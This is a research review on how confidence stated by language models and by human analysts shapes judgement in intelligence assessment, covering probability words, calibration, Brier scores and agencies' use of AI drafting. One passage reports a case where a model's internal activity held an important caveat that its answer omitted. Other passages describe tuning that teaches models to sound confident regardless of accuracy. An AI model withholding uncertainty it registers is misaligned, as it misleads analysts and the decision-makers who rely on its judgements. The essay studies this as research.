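# How confident machine-generated assessments affect human judgement in intelligence analysis

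## Likelihood, confidence and calibration in intelligence assessments

An intelligence assessment is a written judgement about something a government needs to know but cannot easily observe, such as the state of a foreign missile programme or the intentions of an armed group. Analysts work from reporting that is incomplete and sometimes false, so they also have to tell readers how sure they are. Language models, which are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and generate writing, now help draft assessments, often in the same assured language that human analysts use. Readers may accept a poor judgement because of its assured wording, or discount a sound one because a machine produced it. Distinguishing these errors from reasonable trust requires some specific terms, most of which predate language models.

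### Who writes assessments, and who checks them

*AI and expertise*, written by a counterintelligence analyst under the pen name William Martin, describes intelligence as a delegation. Decision-makers hand over their "senses and sense-making" to an intelligence service because they cannot sit in on another government's deliberations or inspect an enemy's missiles themselves. They therefore cannot repeat the work behind an assessment, and depend heavily on the information it gives about its own reliability.

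Readers receive finished intelligence, which is a reviewed, formatted assessment rather than the raw reporting beneath it. In the United States, the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004 required the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the country's intelligence agencies, to make an official or office responsible for ensuring that finished products are timely, objective and independent of politics, as ODNI's *IC Analytic Standards* explains. Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), sets out the detailed rules. Every agency must evaluate its own products against these rules and report the results each year. In Britain, the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA) is responsible for the quality of assessments and leads a profession of more than 1,700 analysts, according to the Joint Intelligence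 Organisation. PHIA (2025) asks that assessments be independent, clear and comprehensive, with full references so that others can audit them.

The CIA (2026) announced in February that its director had ordered the retraction or substantive revision of 19 products, after an outside board examined hundreds of finished reports from the previous decade. The stated reasons were poor tradecraft and a lack of political independence. Analysts seldom find out whether their agency's judgements come true as often as they expect, which is a separate question from whether its reports meet those standards.

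If a general puts the chance of winning a battle at 70% and loses, that one result cannot show whether the judgement was bad or the general was unlucky. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, describes the usual remedy, which is to collect many judgements made at 70% and count how many came true. This is hard to do in national security because important events are rare, officials seldom attach explicit probabilities to their views, and the judgements that matter most are often secret. US agencies have also traditionally resisted systematic scoring on the grounds that it could expose analysts to excessive criticism. When Friedman gave officials at military colleges feedback on their accuracy, every cohort said the idea was new to them.

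Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, argue that agencies adopted the standard techniques analysts learn for reducing bias because respected insiders endorsed them, with little testing of whether they worked. Richards Heuer, the CIA veteran who developed one of the best-known techniques, doubted in 2010 that such tests were needed or feasible. Mandel and Tetlock want agencies to routinely monitor the accuracy of their intelligence products.

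### Words for probability

Agencies mostly express likelihood, the probability that an event has happened or will happen, in words, which people can interpret differently. Sherman Kent, often regarded as the founder of modern intelligence analysis, asked colleagues what they had meant by "serious possibility" in a 1951 estimate on a possible Soviet invasion of Yugoslavia. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, as Mandel and Tetlock recount. The obvious solution is to state likelihood in numbers, and the US Defense Intelligence Agency tried this in two of its main product lines in January 1976, according to *ICs Struggle to Express*, a history on the CIA's website.

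Both countries have since settled on a compromise in which each approved term stands for a range of percentages. US analysts may choose between two sets of terms but should not mix them.

| US terms | US range | British term | British range |
|---|---|---|---|
| almost no chance; remote | 1–5% | remote chance | above 0 to about 5% |
| very unlikely; highly improbable | 5–20% | highly unlikely | about 10–20% |
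| unlikely; improbable | 20–45% | unlikely | about 25–35% |
| roughly even chance; roughly even odds | 45–55% | realistic possibility | about 40% to under 50% |
| likely; probable | 55–80% | likely or probable | about 55–75% |
| very likely; highly probable | 80–95% | highly likely | about 80–90% |
| almost certain; nearly certain | 95–99% | almost certain | about 95% to under 100% |

The US and British scales look alike but differ in places that could matter. A 42% chance is "unlikely" on the US scale and a "realistic possibility" on the British one. The US bands touch, but the British bands have gaps between them, so an event with exactly even odds has no British term. PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) defends the use of words on the grounds that most intelligence judgements do not rest on quantitative data, and that a figure such as 55% would look more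 precise than it is.

A former US analyst complains in The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick* that only a tiny percentage of the thousands of assessments the analyst wrote and edited used the official framework. According to the essay, analysts write "likely" and "unlikely" because the words are convenient, and their debates over "likely" versus "very likely" do little for the customer. The essay proposes four probability bands instead of seven. This is one person's recollection, but it also bears on machine drafting, because an approved word on the page is weak evidence that a person or a machine worked out a probability.

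### Likelihood and analytic confidence

Analysts rate the likelihood of an event separately from the quality of the grounds for that estimate, which they express as low, moderate or high analytic confidence. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and nobody expects further evidence to change that. An analyst might also give a 50% chance that an obscure general will seize power, simply for lack of information, but a single good report could move that figure to 10% or 90%.

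PHIA bases the British confidence rating on the information available, the rigour with which analysts examined it, and the complexity and volatility of the subject. A written statement accompanies the rating and explains why doubt remains and, where appropriate, how to reduce it. ODNI likewise bases confidence on the logic and evidence behind a judgement, including the quantity and quality of the sources.

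A sentence that states both likelihood and confidence might read: "We assess with moderate confidence that the northern port is likely (55–80%) to reopen by June." ODNI forbids US analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because readers may confuse them. A hurried reader could easily think that "moderate confidence" lowers the stated probability. A US analyst would split the sentence: "The northern port is likely to reopen by June. We have moderate confidence in this judgement, because two independent sources support it but neither has direct access to the port authority." The longer version also gives a reason, which the reader can question.

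### What people mean by "confidence"

The analytic rating is only one of several things called confidence. A language model drafting the judgement about the port may write, without hedging, that the port will reopen by June, in which case the wording conveys the confidence. It may instead attach a figure, such as 85%. Researchers who study language models usually call this figure the model's confidence, though an intelligence analyst would call it a likelihood. The two are the same for a claim that is either true or false, because being 85% sure that the port will reopen means giving the reopening a probability of 85%.

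The software might also display a notice that the system scored 94% in testing. That score measures performance on a set of past questions, so it applies to the judgement about the port only as far as those questions resembled this one. The same notice would appear beside every answer, including the system's worst. An analytic confidence rating, by contrast, is supposed to be based on an inspection of the evidence for the particular judgement, but a model can print "moderate confidence" when no such inspection has taken place.

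Finally, an official reading an assessment may end up more or less certain than the text warrants. Researchers have to measure the official's certainty by asking the official or observing what the official does. Two terms help to distinguish the reader's certainty from what is in the text. Expressed confidence is the certainty a source conveys through a figure, probability words or an assertive tone. A confidence cue is anything a reader may take as a sign of reliability, including all of these and other features such as a colour code.

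### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

Expressed confidence is useful to a reader if it tracks the truth, which it can do in two ways. The more familiar is calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often the source is right. *Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting* applies the standard test: about 20% of all forecasts made at 20% should come true, about 30% of those made at 30%, and so on. A source that gives 90% to each of 100 claims is overconfident by 20 percentage points if 70 prove true, and one that gives 60% to each is underconfident by the same amount if 80 prove true.

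Human officials' calibration is a low standard for machines to meet. Between 2015 and 2023, Friedman surveyed 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners at four military education programmes, collecting 63,130 probability judgements. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true 58% of the time. About 96% of the participants would have scored better if they had made every judgement with less certainty. These were quick survey answers, though, not reviewed assessments. Studies of real intelligence forecasts have had different results. David Mandel and Alan Barnes examined 1,514 forecasts by a Canadian intelligence unit and found them underconfident, while two smaller US studies had mixed results.

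Anyone trying to correct miscalibrated judgements needs to know whether they are overconfident or underconfident. Mandel and Tetlock worry that agencies warn analysts so insistently against overconfidence that the analysts hedge everything, which leaves decision-makers with less information than the evidence supports. The same could happen with a machine, because instructing a model to sound less sure improves its calibration only if it was overconfident to begin with.

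A source that gives 70% to every claim and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but it does not help a reader tell true claims from false ones. It lacks discrimination, which is the extent to which a source's confidence is higher when it is right than when it is wrong. The psychology paper *Metacognition about the past and future* measures the two separately, with overconfidence as average confidence minus average accuracy and discrimination as the "area under the ROC curve". This area is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer carries higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means no discrimination, and 1 means perfect separation.

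The Brier score combines both qualities in one number. For each claim, take the stated probability, subtract 1 if the claim proved true or 0 if it proved false, and square the result. The score is the average over all *N* claims:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (stated probability − outcome)²

Lower scores are better, and a perfect score is zero. A claim given a 90% probability receives a penalty of (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if it is true and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, which is 81 times as large, if it is false. The following example compares three invented sources, each of which makes 100 claims and gets 70 right.

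| Confidence given | Overconfidence | Average confidence when right / when wrong | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% to all 100 claims | 20 points | 90% / 90% | 0.25 |
| 70% to all 100 claims | none | 70% / 70% | 0.21 |
| 90% to 60 claims (54 true), 40% to 40 claims (16 true) | none | 79% / 50% | 0.15 |

The overconfident source scores (70 × 0.01 + 30 × 0.81) ÷ 100 = 0.25. A source that gave 50% to every claim would get the same score, so overconfidence has cancelled out the benefit of being right more often than not. Lowering every figure to 70% corrects the calibration and improves the score to 0.21. Sorting the claims brings a larger gain, lowering the score to 0.15.

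Computing any of these measures requires knowing how the claims turned out, so the missing records described earlier are a serious handicap. To score a word such as "likely", an evaluator must also choose a number for it, for instance 67.5%, the midpoint of the US band.

### Trusting too much and too little

Discrimination is useful because a reader has to decide whether to accept each claim. Over-reliance means following machine advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. If an analyst accepts all 100 claims from the source that gives 70% to everything, the analyst makes 30 errors, all of over-reliance. With the source that sorts its claims, the analyst can accept the 60 at 90% and reject the 40 at 40%. This leaves 22 errors, 6 of over-reliance and 16 of under-reliance. The total is lower, but most of the errors are now under-reliance. Whether that is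 an improvement depends on how much harm each kind of error does, since missing a real attack warning and acting on a false one are rarely equally bad.

Psychologists use two more terms for the habits that can lead to these errors. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to discount advice because it comes from a machine, even when the advice is reliable. These habits do not always produce errors, because an analyst who accepts a machine's advice without checking it will still be right whenever the machine is. To show over-reliance, a study must therefore find that people agreed with the machine when it was wrong.

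### How far agencies use language models for drafting

On 9 April 2026, CIA Deputy Director Michael Ellis disclosed that a machine had written one of the agency's intelligence reports. He was speaking at an event held by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a nonprofit that works on technology and national security. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) reported that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Politico, whose opening paragraphs appear in OODA Loop's *CIA is trusting AI to help analyze intel from human spies*, called it the CIA's "first-ever autonomous intelligence report", and Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) described it as written without human involvement. SCSP's own summary, *AI+Intelligence Summit*, uses the weaker phrase "AI-assisted". The news accounts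 support the claim that a machine wrote the report, but SCSP's wording is a reason for some caution about how little people contributed. Even if no person drafted the report, someone may have reviewed it.

It was also not clearly the first of its kind outside the CIA. In June 2025 Breaking Defense reported that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, was already labelling products made by AI as "machine-generated GEOINT" (short for geospatial intelligence). Its director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, said that "no human hands" took part in producing or distributing these products.

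Fully automatic reports still appear to be rare, but assisted drafting is becoming routine. The CIA had more than 300 AI projects in 2025, and Ellis expects AI "coworkers" on all of its analytic platforms within two years. According to Defense One, they will help to draft key judgements and compare drafts with tradecraft standards, but will not "do the thinking" for analysts. The CIA's director also spoke of "widespread adoption of AI" while insisting that only people can decide which path to follow (Ratcliffe, 2026, *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*). Across the Pentagon, 1.5 million people use the GenAI.mil service, some of them to draft reports to Congress (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*). In spring 2026, a false report about a Chinese ship, prepared with the help of AI, set US military planning in motion,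 according to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026).

Ellis's division of labour is harder to maintain than it sounds, because key judgements state a likelihood, and whatever drafts them also proposes how sure the reader should be. A check against tradecraft standards can confirm that a draft uses an approved probability word, describes its sources and keeps confidence out of the likelihood sentence, but a language model can meet all these requirements and still be right only 58% of the time when it writes "very likely".

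## How well language models' stated confidence matches their accuracy

The best language models tested in 2026 give fairly well-calibrated percentages on questions that have a known answer. Weaker models do much worse, and many models are overconfident on hard questions. There is far less evidence about calibration on forecasts and on judgements about conflicting reports, which make up much of intelligence work. Models also express confidence in several ways, and a model that is well calibrated in one may not be in another.

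### Where a model's confidence comes from

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every token that could come next, and the software picks one, usually with some randomness. Suppose an analyst asks whether a port will reopen by June and allows only "yes" or "no". If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9, that figure is one measure of its confidence. The analyst rarely sees it, because many commercial services do not reveal token probabilities.

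An analyst can also measure a model's confidence by asking it the same question twenty times. If 18 of the answers are "yes", agreement is 90%. For one-word answers, agreement should roughly match the token probability, because each answer is a draw from the same probabilities. The two measures differ when the model writes out its reasoning first. Once the reasoning ends with "so the port will reopen", the token "yes" is almost certain to follow, however weak the reasoning was. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) ran into this problem when comparing token probabilities with stated confidence. Repeated runs can follow different lines of reasoning, so disagreement among them may still reveal doubt.

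A model can also state its confidence as a percentage when asked. It generates this figure as text rather than reading it from the token probabilities, and it tends to favour round numbers, as people do. In one test by Michael and colleagues, ordinary chat models gave a multiple of 5% in 91% of their answers. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did so in 61%. Fewer than 1% of token probabilities were multiples of 5%.

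Most drafts contain no percentage, so the reader can judge the model's confidence only from its tone. A model may write "The port will reopen by June" and then give 70% when the analyst asks how sure it is. *Teaching Metacognition in Humans Versus Artificial Intelligence*, from the Association for Psychological Science, gives two possible reasons why an answer may not express doubt. The model may have no internal sign that its answer is uncertain, or it may have one but leave it out because training has taught it to please people. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 contains some evidence of the second possibility. Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into readable text on conversations that its monitoring had flagged as concerning. In some of them, the translation contained an important caveat that the answer omitted. Because these conversations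 were selected and mostly involved an early version of the model, they do not show how common such omissions are.

Researchers often summarise calibration with the expected calibration error. They group answers by confidence, measure the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Suppose a model assigns 90% confidence to 60 answers and gets 42 (70%) right, and assigns 60% confidence to another 40 and gets 24 (60%) right. The gaps are 20 points and zero, so the error is (0.6 × 20) + (0.4 × 0) = 12 points.

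In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) used this measure to compare different confidence signals from the same models. They asked six open models how likely each option in multiple-choice questions was to be right, including the wrong options. For the chat version of Meta's Llama 3.1 (70B), the error was 11 points when they used the probability of the token "true", 41 when the model stated a percentage, and 45 when it chose a phrase between "very low" and "very high".

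Confidence also depended on who appeared to have given the answer. The models' stated percentages averaged 18 points higher when an answer appeared in the conversation as the model's own than when the same answer appeared as the user's. An analyst might therefore get a better-calibrated figure by presenting the model's draft judgement to it as the analyst's own. The effect may be weaker in the leading commercial models, which are much larger than the six tested.

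These differences help explain why researchers disagree about whether models can recognise the limits of their knowledge. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication* (2025) attributes the conflicting results partly to how studies measure confidence. Some ask the model for its confidence, while others infer it from the model's workings.

### What training does to calibration

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a vast amount of text. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose that "yes" follows in 70% of similar passages and "no" in the rest. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 95% has an average penalty of −(0.7 × ln 0.95 + 0.3 × ln 0.05), or about 0.93. A model that gives it 70% has an average penalty of about 0.61, the lowest possible.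 Pretraining therefore pushes the model's probability towards the true frequency.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a general version of this argument. If scaling a model's high probabilities up or down would reduce its average penalty, then training has not yet minimised that penalty. A model flexible enough to make that adjustment should therefore end up roughly calibrated. The proof covers only a weak form of calibration, but the argument is consistent with OpenAI's published results for GPT-4, which show that the model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before further training.

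Pretraining calibrates a model's predictions of text, and the text may be false. If most writing on a subject repeats a false claim, a model that predicts that writing well will repeat it too. Models also make errors when the text is accurate. A person's birthday can't be inferred from their name, so a model cannot work out a birthday that it has hardly seen. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

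Developers then tune the model to follow instructions and give answers people like. In a common method, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to produce answers the second model scores highly. Leng and colleagues (2025) found that such scoring models often give higher scores to confident answers, whether or not they are right, so the language model learns to sound confident.

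Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared each of their six models with its untuned version. Tuning raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 percentage points but added 13 points to the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Putting the questions in a chat format added almost 3 more points. In a small version of Alibaba's Qwen3, accuracy rose from 68% to 70% while calibration error rose from 4 points to 24. Tuning combines several steps, so the comparison cannot show how much of the increase in calibration error came from training on human preferences.

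Asking a tuned model for a percentage can recover some of the calibration lost in tuning. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) found that the percentages stated by ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude were typically better calibrated than token probabilities, often with about half the error. Michael and colleagues found only a slight advantage for stated confidence in three later models, and in the Llama figures above it did worse. No confidence measure is best for every model and type of question, so an agency has to test the one it plans to show its analysts.

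### Why grading rewards guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of guessing correctly has an expected score of 0.3 if it guesses and zero if it abstains, so guessing gives a higher score on average even when the guess is probably wrong.

A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If *p* is the chance that the guess is right and *k* is the penalty, then:

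Expected score of a guess = *p* − (1 − *p*) × *k*

| Chance that the guess is right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 point | Penalty of 9 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −6.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

"I don't know" still scores zero, so a model should answer only where the table shows a positive number. With a penalty of 1 point, it should answer when it has more than a 50% chance of being right, and with a penalty of 9 points, the threshold is 90%. Kalai and colleagues want test-setters to state the threshold in the instructions. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know".

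Their argument explains why a developer who wants high scores would build a model that guesses. It does not show how much of today's overconfidence comes from grading, and it explains why models don't answer "I don't know" better than it explains their assured tone. On a multiple-choice test graded right or wrong, a model that picks option B and states 30% confidence gets the same mark as one that picks B without comment, so the grading neither rewards nor penalizes stating uncertainty.

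### Results on questions with known answers

Michael and colleagues tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. On average, the models gave their preferred answers 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident when judging whether a supplied answer was false and when solving logic problems from the US law school admission test, of which they got 59% right. But on easier science and reading questions, all but the smallest model were underconfident.

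The models' stated confidence falls as questions get harder, but less than their accuracy does, so it is too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. Psychologists call this pattern in people the hard-easy effect. Subtracting nine points from every confidence figure would therefore correct the average but worsen the underconfidence on easy questions. The evidence on logic problems is thin because the researchers removed answers they could not score and kept only questions that every model had answered, which left 86 of the 230 problems.

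ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested fifteen models, including several released in early 2026. They wrote 200 four-option questions and kept them private so that no model could have learned the answers. The questions covered spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, the exact wording of well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Each model stated a probability for its chosen answer, and the researchers calculated Brier scores, where lower is better.

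| Source of the answers | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 |
| One human volunteer | 0.105 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning effort | 0.117 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning effort | 0.141 |
| Random guesses, each given 25% | 0.188 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 |

Five of the fifteen models scored worse than they would have by guessing at random and stating 25% confidence each time. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small and fairly new model, stated either about 25% or more than 80% confidence for almost every answer. The volunteer scored nearly as well as the best models despite getting only 70.5% of the answers right, against 82.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Since the Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration, the volunteer's confidence figures must have been more informative. But one person with internet access and a minute per question is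 a weak benchmark for people in general. On the unknowable questions, the better models stated 25% confidence and were right more often than that, so they were underconfident where overconfidence might seem most likely.

The newest models have been tested on a simpler skill, declining to answer when their answer would be wrong. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. A model's net score is the percentage it gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong, with no penalty for declining. Artificial Analysis (2025), the company behind the test, reported that the leading models scored barely above zero when it was released in November 2025. The company has since removed questions that had become too easy, yet Claude Fable 5.2 scores 67 on the revised version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

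Claude Fable 5.2 gets 79% of the questions right, so its net score implies that it gets about 12% wrong. About 13% of its definite answers are therefore false. When it doesn't get a question right, it gives a wrong answer more than half the time. Two of Google's Gemini 4 models do so only 4% of the time, and otherwise decline or answer in part. A low rate can simply mean that a model declines a lot, and the tiny model LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest rate, at 8%.

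Newer models are not always more cautious. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on the public AA-Omniscience questions and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was slightly lower, though the difference was within the margin of error. An analyst who switched to the newer model would get more correct answers but also have more false statements to catch.

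Developers can train a model to predict its own accuracy, but this ability may not carry over to new subjects. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, trained ten open models to estimate, before answering, whether they would get a factual question right. On questions similar to the training material, the estimates tracked the models' accuracy. On other subjects, they tracked consistency, meaning how concentrated a model's probabilities were on one answer. Such an estimate can help a reader identify questions on which a model's answers vary, but not mistakes the model makes consistently.

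### Forecasts and conflicting reports

A forecast differs from a factual question because no text yet contains the answer. In the eleven-model study, the test closest to forecasting has the model guess a person's age at death from their sex and an age they have already reached. The model also gives the probability that its guess will be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Michael and colleagues could calculate the correct probability from US life tables.

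Reasoning models did well, with average confidence of 53.5% against a true probability of 54.2%. Chat models averaged 66.5% confidence against a true probability of 52.8%. The hard-easy effect appeared again. Across all the models, confidence averaged 34% for guesses within one year, when the true figure was under 10%, and 81% for guesses within 20 years, when it was 92%. Claude Haiku 3, an older chat model, gave almost the same confidence however hard the task was. The reasoning models' result is encouraging, but it comes from a stable population with published death rates, which may have been in the training data, and no equivalent table exists for events such as coups.

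Trent Cash and colleagues (2025) asked people and language models to predict American football games and Academy Award winners, and to play a game of identifying drawings. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, both groups tended to expect better results than they got, and their success rates were fairly similar. When the researchers asked afterwards how well they had done, people tended to adjust their estimates towards their actual results, but the models did not. Cash gives the example of a person who predicts 18 correct answers, gets 15 and then estimates about 16. An analyst who asks a model to review its own finished work may therefore learn little about how well it went.

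*Quantifying Uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and Christie, 2024), a poster of early results from the same project, separates calibration from discrimination, the ability to tell one's right predictions from one's wrong ones. On football games, ChatGPT was well calibrated, Google's Bard was marginally overconfident and people were slightly underconfident. All three were poor at discrimination. Gamma, the correlation used to measure it, ranged from 0.05 to 0.24, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Both chatbots are now several generations old.

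Professional analysts have done much better on their own subject. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) studied the 1,514 Canadian forecasts mentioned earlier, which came from about six years of real reports. Two teams covering the Middle East and Africa in Canada's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat made the forecasts (Yirka, 2014, *Researchers measure accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*). Both calibration and discrimination were very good, and senior analysts discriminated better than junior ones. The analysts were slightly underconfident, and Mandel wrote in Policy Options that they were more underconfident on harder forecasts, whereas the eleven models were overconfident on hard questions.

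The Canadian analysts and the models answered different questions, so the Canadian result does not prove that analysts forecast better than models. Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, raised the same concern about comparing the Canadian analysts with the experts in earlier studies. In a fair comparison, analysts and a current model would answer the same questions with the same information on the same day.

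None of these tests requires a model to weigh contradictory reports. The findings of Yax and colleagues are a reason for caution about that task. If an adversary plants the same false story with three sources and one honest source disagrees, a model might give the majority's account in all twenty of an analyst's repeated runs. That perfect agreement would reflect how one-sided the file is, and a confidence figure that tracks consistency would also be high. An agency could measure the problem with old case files whose outcomes it now knows, if the model's training data did not include those outcomes.

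### How models use probability words

Mandel gave examples of the Canadian scoring in Policy Options, where "very unlikely" counted as one chance in ten and "almost certain" as nine in ten. A language model drafting an assessment might use the same words for different probabilities.

*Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (2022) tested two early language models, GPT-2 and a version of RoBERTa, and found that probability words had very little influence on their answers. Further training on examples made for the purpose quickly corrected this weakness and brought high accuracy.

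Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024) compared people with later models such as GPT-4 more fully in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*. Their reference was surveys of the percentages that people attach to each probability phrase. They used both English and Chinese, because a phrase and its translation may not suggest the same odds. They also proposed four measures of consistency, which test whether a model changes its wording when the statistics it is given change.

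An agency could adapt this method to its own scale of probability terms. It could give a model evidence that implies a 70% chance, check that the draft says "likely", then change the evidence to imply 30% and check that the draft says "unlikely". This would test only whether the model picks the right word for a given probability. In real work, the model also has to estimate the probability from the reporting.

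## Why readers take confident wording as a sign of accuracy

People tend to assume that a source that sounds sure knows more than one that sounds doubtful. Psychologists call this rule of thumb the confidence heuristic. The rule is sensible for sources that sound surer when they are right, but readers who apply it to a source that sounds equally sure of everything, as a language model may, will misjudge its accuracy.

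### When assurance is a useful sign

Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018), in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, illustrate the heuristic with two friends choosing between restaurants. One friend's sister has eaten at both places, so that friend states a preference more confidently, and the other does well to agree even without hearing the reason. The heuristic works if people express confidence in proportion to what they know, and if speaker and listener want the same outcome. A used-car dealer may know far more about a car than the customer, but the customer has good reason to ignore the dealer's confidence because the two want different outcomes.

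Pulford and colleagues tested the heuristic on pairs of students. Each student had an image of a suspect, made with the software that British police use, and both saw the same nine photographs. One image closely resembled one of the photographs and the other resembled none of them. The students could talk but not show each other their images, and they earned most if both picked the culprit. The student with the better image persuaded the other in 61% of trials and was persuaded in 32%. In an easier task with geometric shapes, the figures were 86% and 8%. The effect was similar when students typed messages instead of talking face to face, which suggests that words convey confidence without voice or gesture, and that a written assessment probably can too.

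A language model may sound more confident than is justified, because its training tends to reward confident answers. This can mislead readers if they don't notice it.

Early experiments on advice could not establish why people find confident advisers persuasive, even when the advisers are human. *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making* (Sniezek and Buckley, 1995) introduced the design that most researchers on the subject now use. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* describes its usual form, in which a "judge" answers a question, sees an adviser's answer and may then revise. A judge who first estimates 100, sees advice of 140 and settles on 130 has moved 30 of the 40 units, so the advice has a weight of 75%. Sniezek and Buckley and several later teams found that confident advisers were more persuasive. But as Sah, Moore and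 MacCoun (2013) point out in *Cheap talk and credibility*, these advisers stated their real confidence. Because the confident ones were often more accurate, the judges may simply have been using good information.

In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone (2004) asked college students to compare two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chance that various stocks would rise. One was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. According to Sah and colleagues, both advisers made the same predictions about which stocks would rise and were right 18 times out of 24, but the overconfident one was 15 percentage points more confident, giving 80%, for example, where the other gave 65%. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. Confidence affected how knowledgeable they thought each adviser was and,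 in the third experiment, how many correct predictions they thought each had made.

The students may have relied on more than confidence. When a stock rose, a forecast of 80% looked better than one of 65%, so a student who judged each case separately would have seen the overconfident adviser do better most of the time.

### How much a confident answer should change a reader's mind

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives the change that confident wording justifies:

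Posterior odds = prior odds × P(confident wording if right) / P(confident wording if wrong)

The odds are the chance that a claim is right divided by the chance that it is wrong, so a 50% chance means odds of 1 and a 90% chance means odds of 9. The prior odds are the reader's odds before taking the wording into account, and the posterior odds are the reader's odds afterwards. The probability equals the odds divided by the odds plus one.

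In an invented example, an analyst sounds sure in 60% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, while a language model sounds sure in 95% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones.

| | Analyst | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Sounds sure when right | 60% | 95% |
| Sounds sure when wrong | 10% | 90% |
| Ratio of the two | 6 | 1.06 |
| Justified belief in a sure-sounding claim, starting from 50% | 86% | 51% |
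| Justified belief in a sure-sounding claim, starting from 90% | 98% | 90.5% |

If a reader starts from even odds that a claim is true, the analyst's confident wording multiplies those odds by 6, which gives a probability of about 86% (6 ÷ 7). The model's confident wording multiplies them by only 1.06, which gives about 51%. A reader who has learned the first ratio from human colleagues and applies it to the model will put the claim at 86% when the wording justifies 51%.

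If the model is right 90% of the time on questions like this one, the reader starts with odds of 9 to 1, and the confident wording raises them only to 9.5 to 1. The reader can then reasonably be about 90% sure of the claim, almost entirely because of the model's record. A reader who instead applies the analyst's ratio to the starting odds will be 98% sure. That reader will expect about one error in 55 confidently worded claims, when about one in ten will be wrong.

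High trust in a confident machine does not prove that its wording has misled anyone. To show that it has, researchers have to change the wording while keeping the answers the same, or check whether readers believe right answers more than wrong ones.

The second test measures discrimination, for which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The analyst's tone alone would score 0.75 and the model's 0.525. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviewed how well signals such as token probabilities separate language models' right answers from their wrong ones. The scores were mostly between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions, so a model's internal signals can be about as informative as the invented analyst's tone. The paper also found that most leading models seldom decline to answer, so readers get little warning from refusals either.

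### What readers can tell from a model's answer

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much of this information reaches readers. Across their experiments, 301 people in the United States read questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The participants did not see the model's token probabilities, which the researchers used as a measure of its confidence. The table gives discrimination scores for explanations in the models' ordinary style.

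| Model | Model's own confidence | Readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
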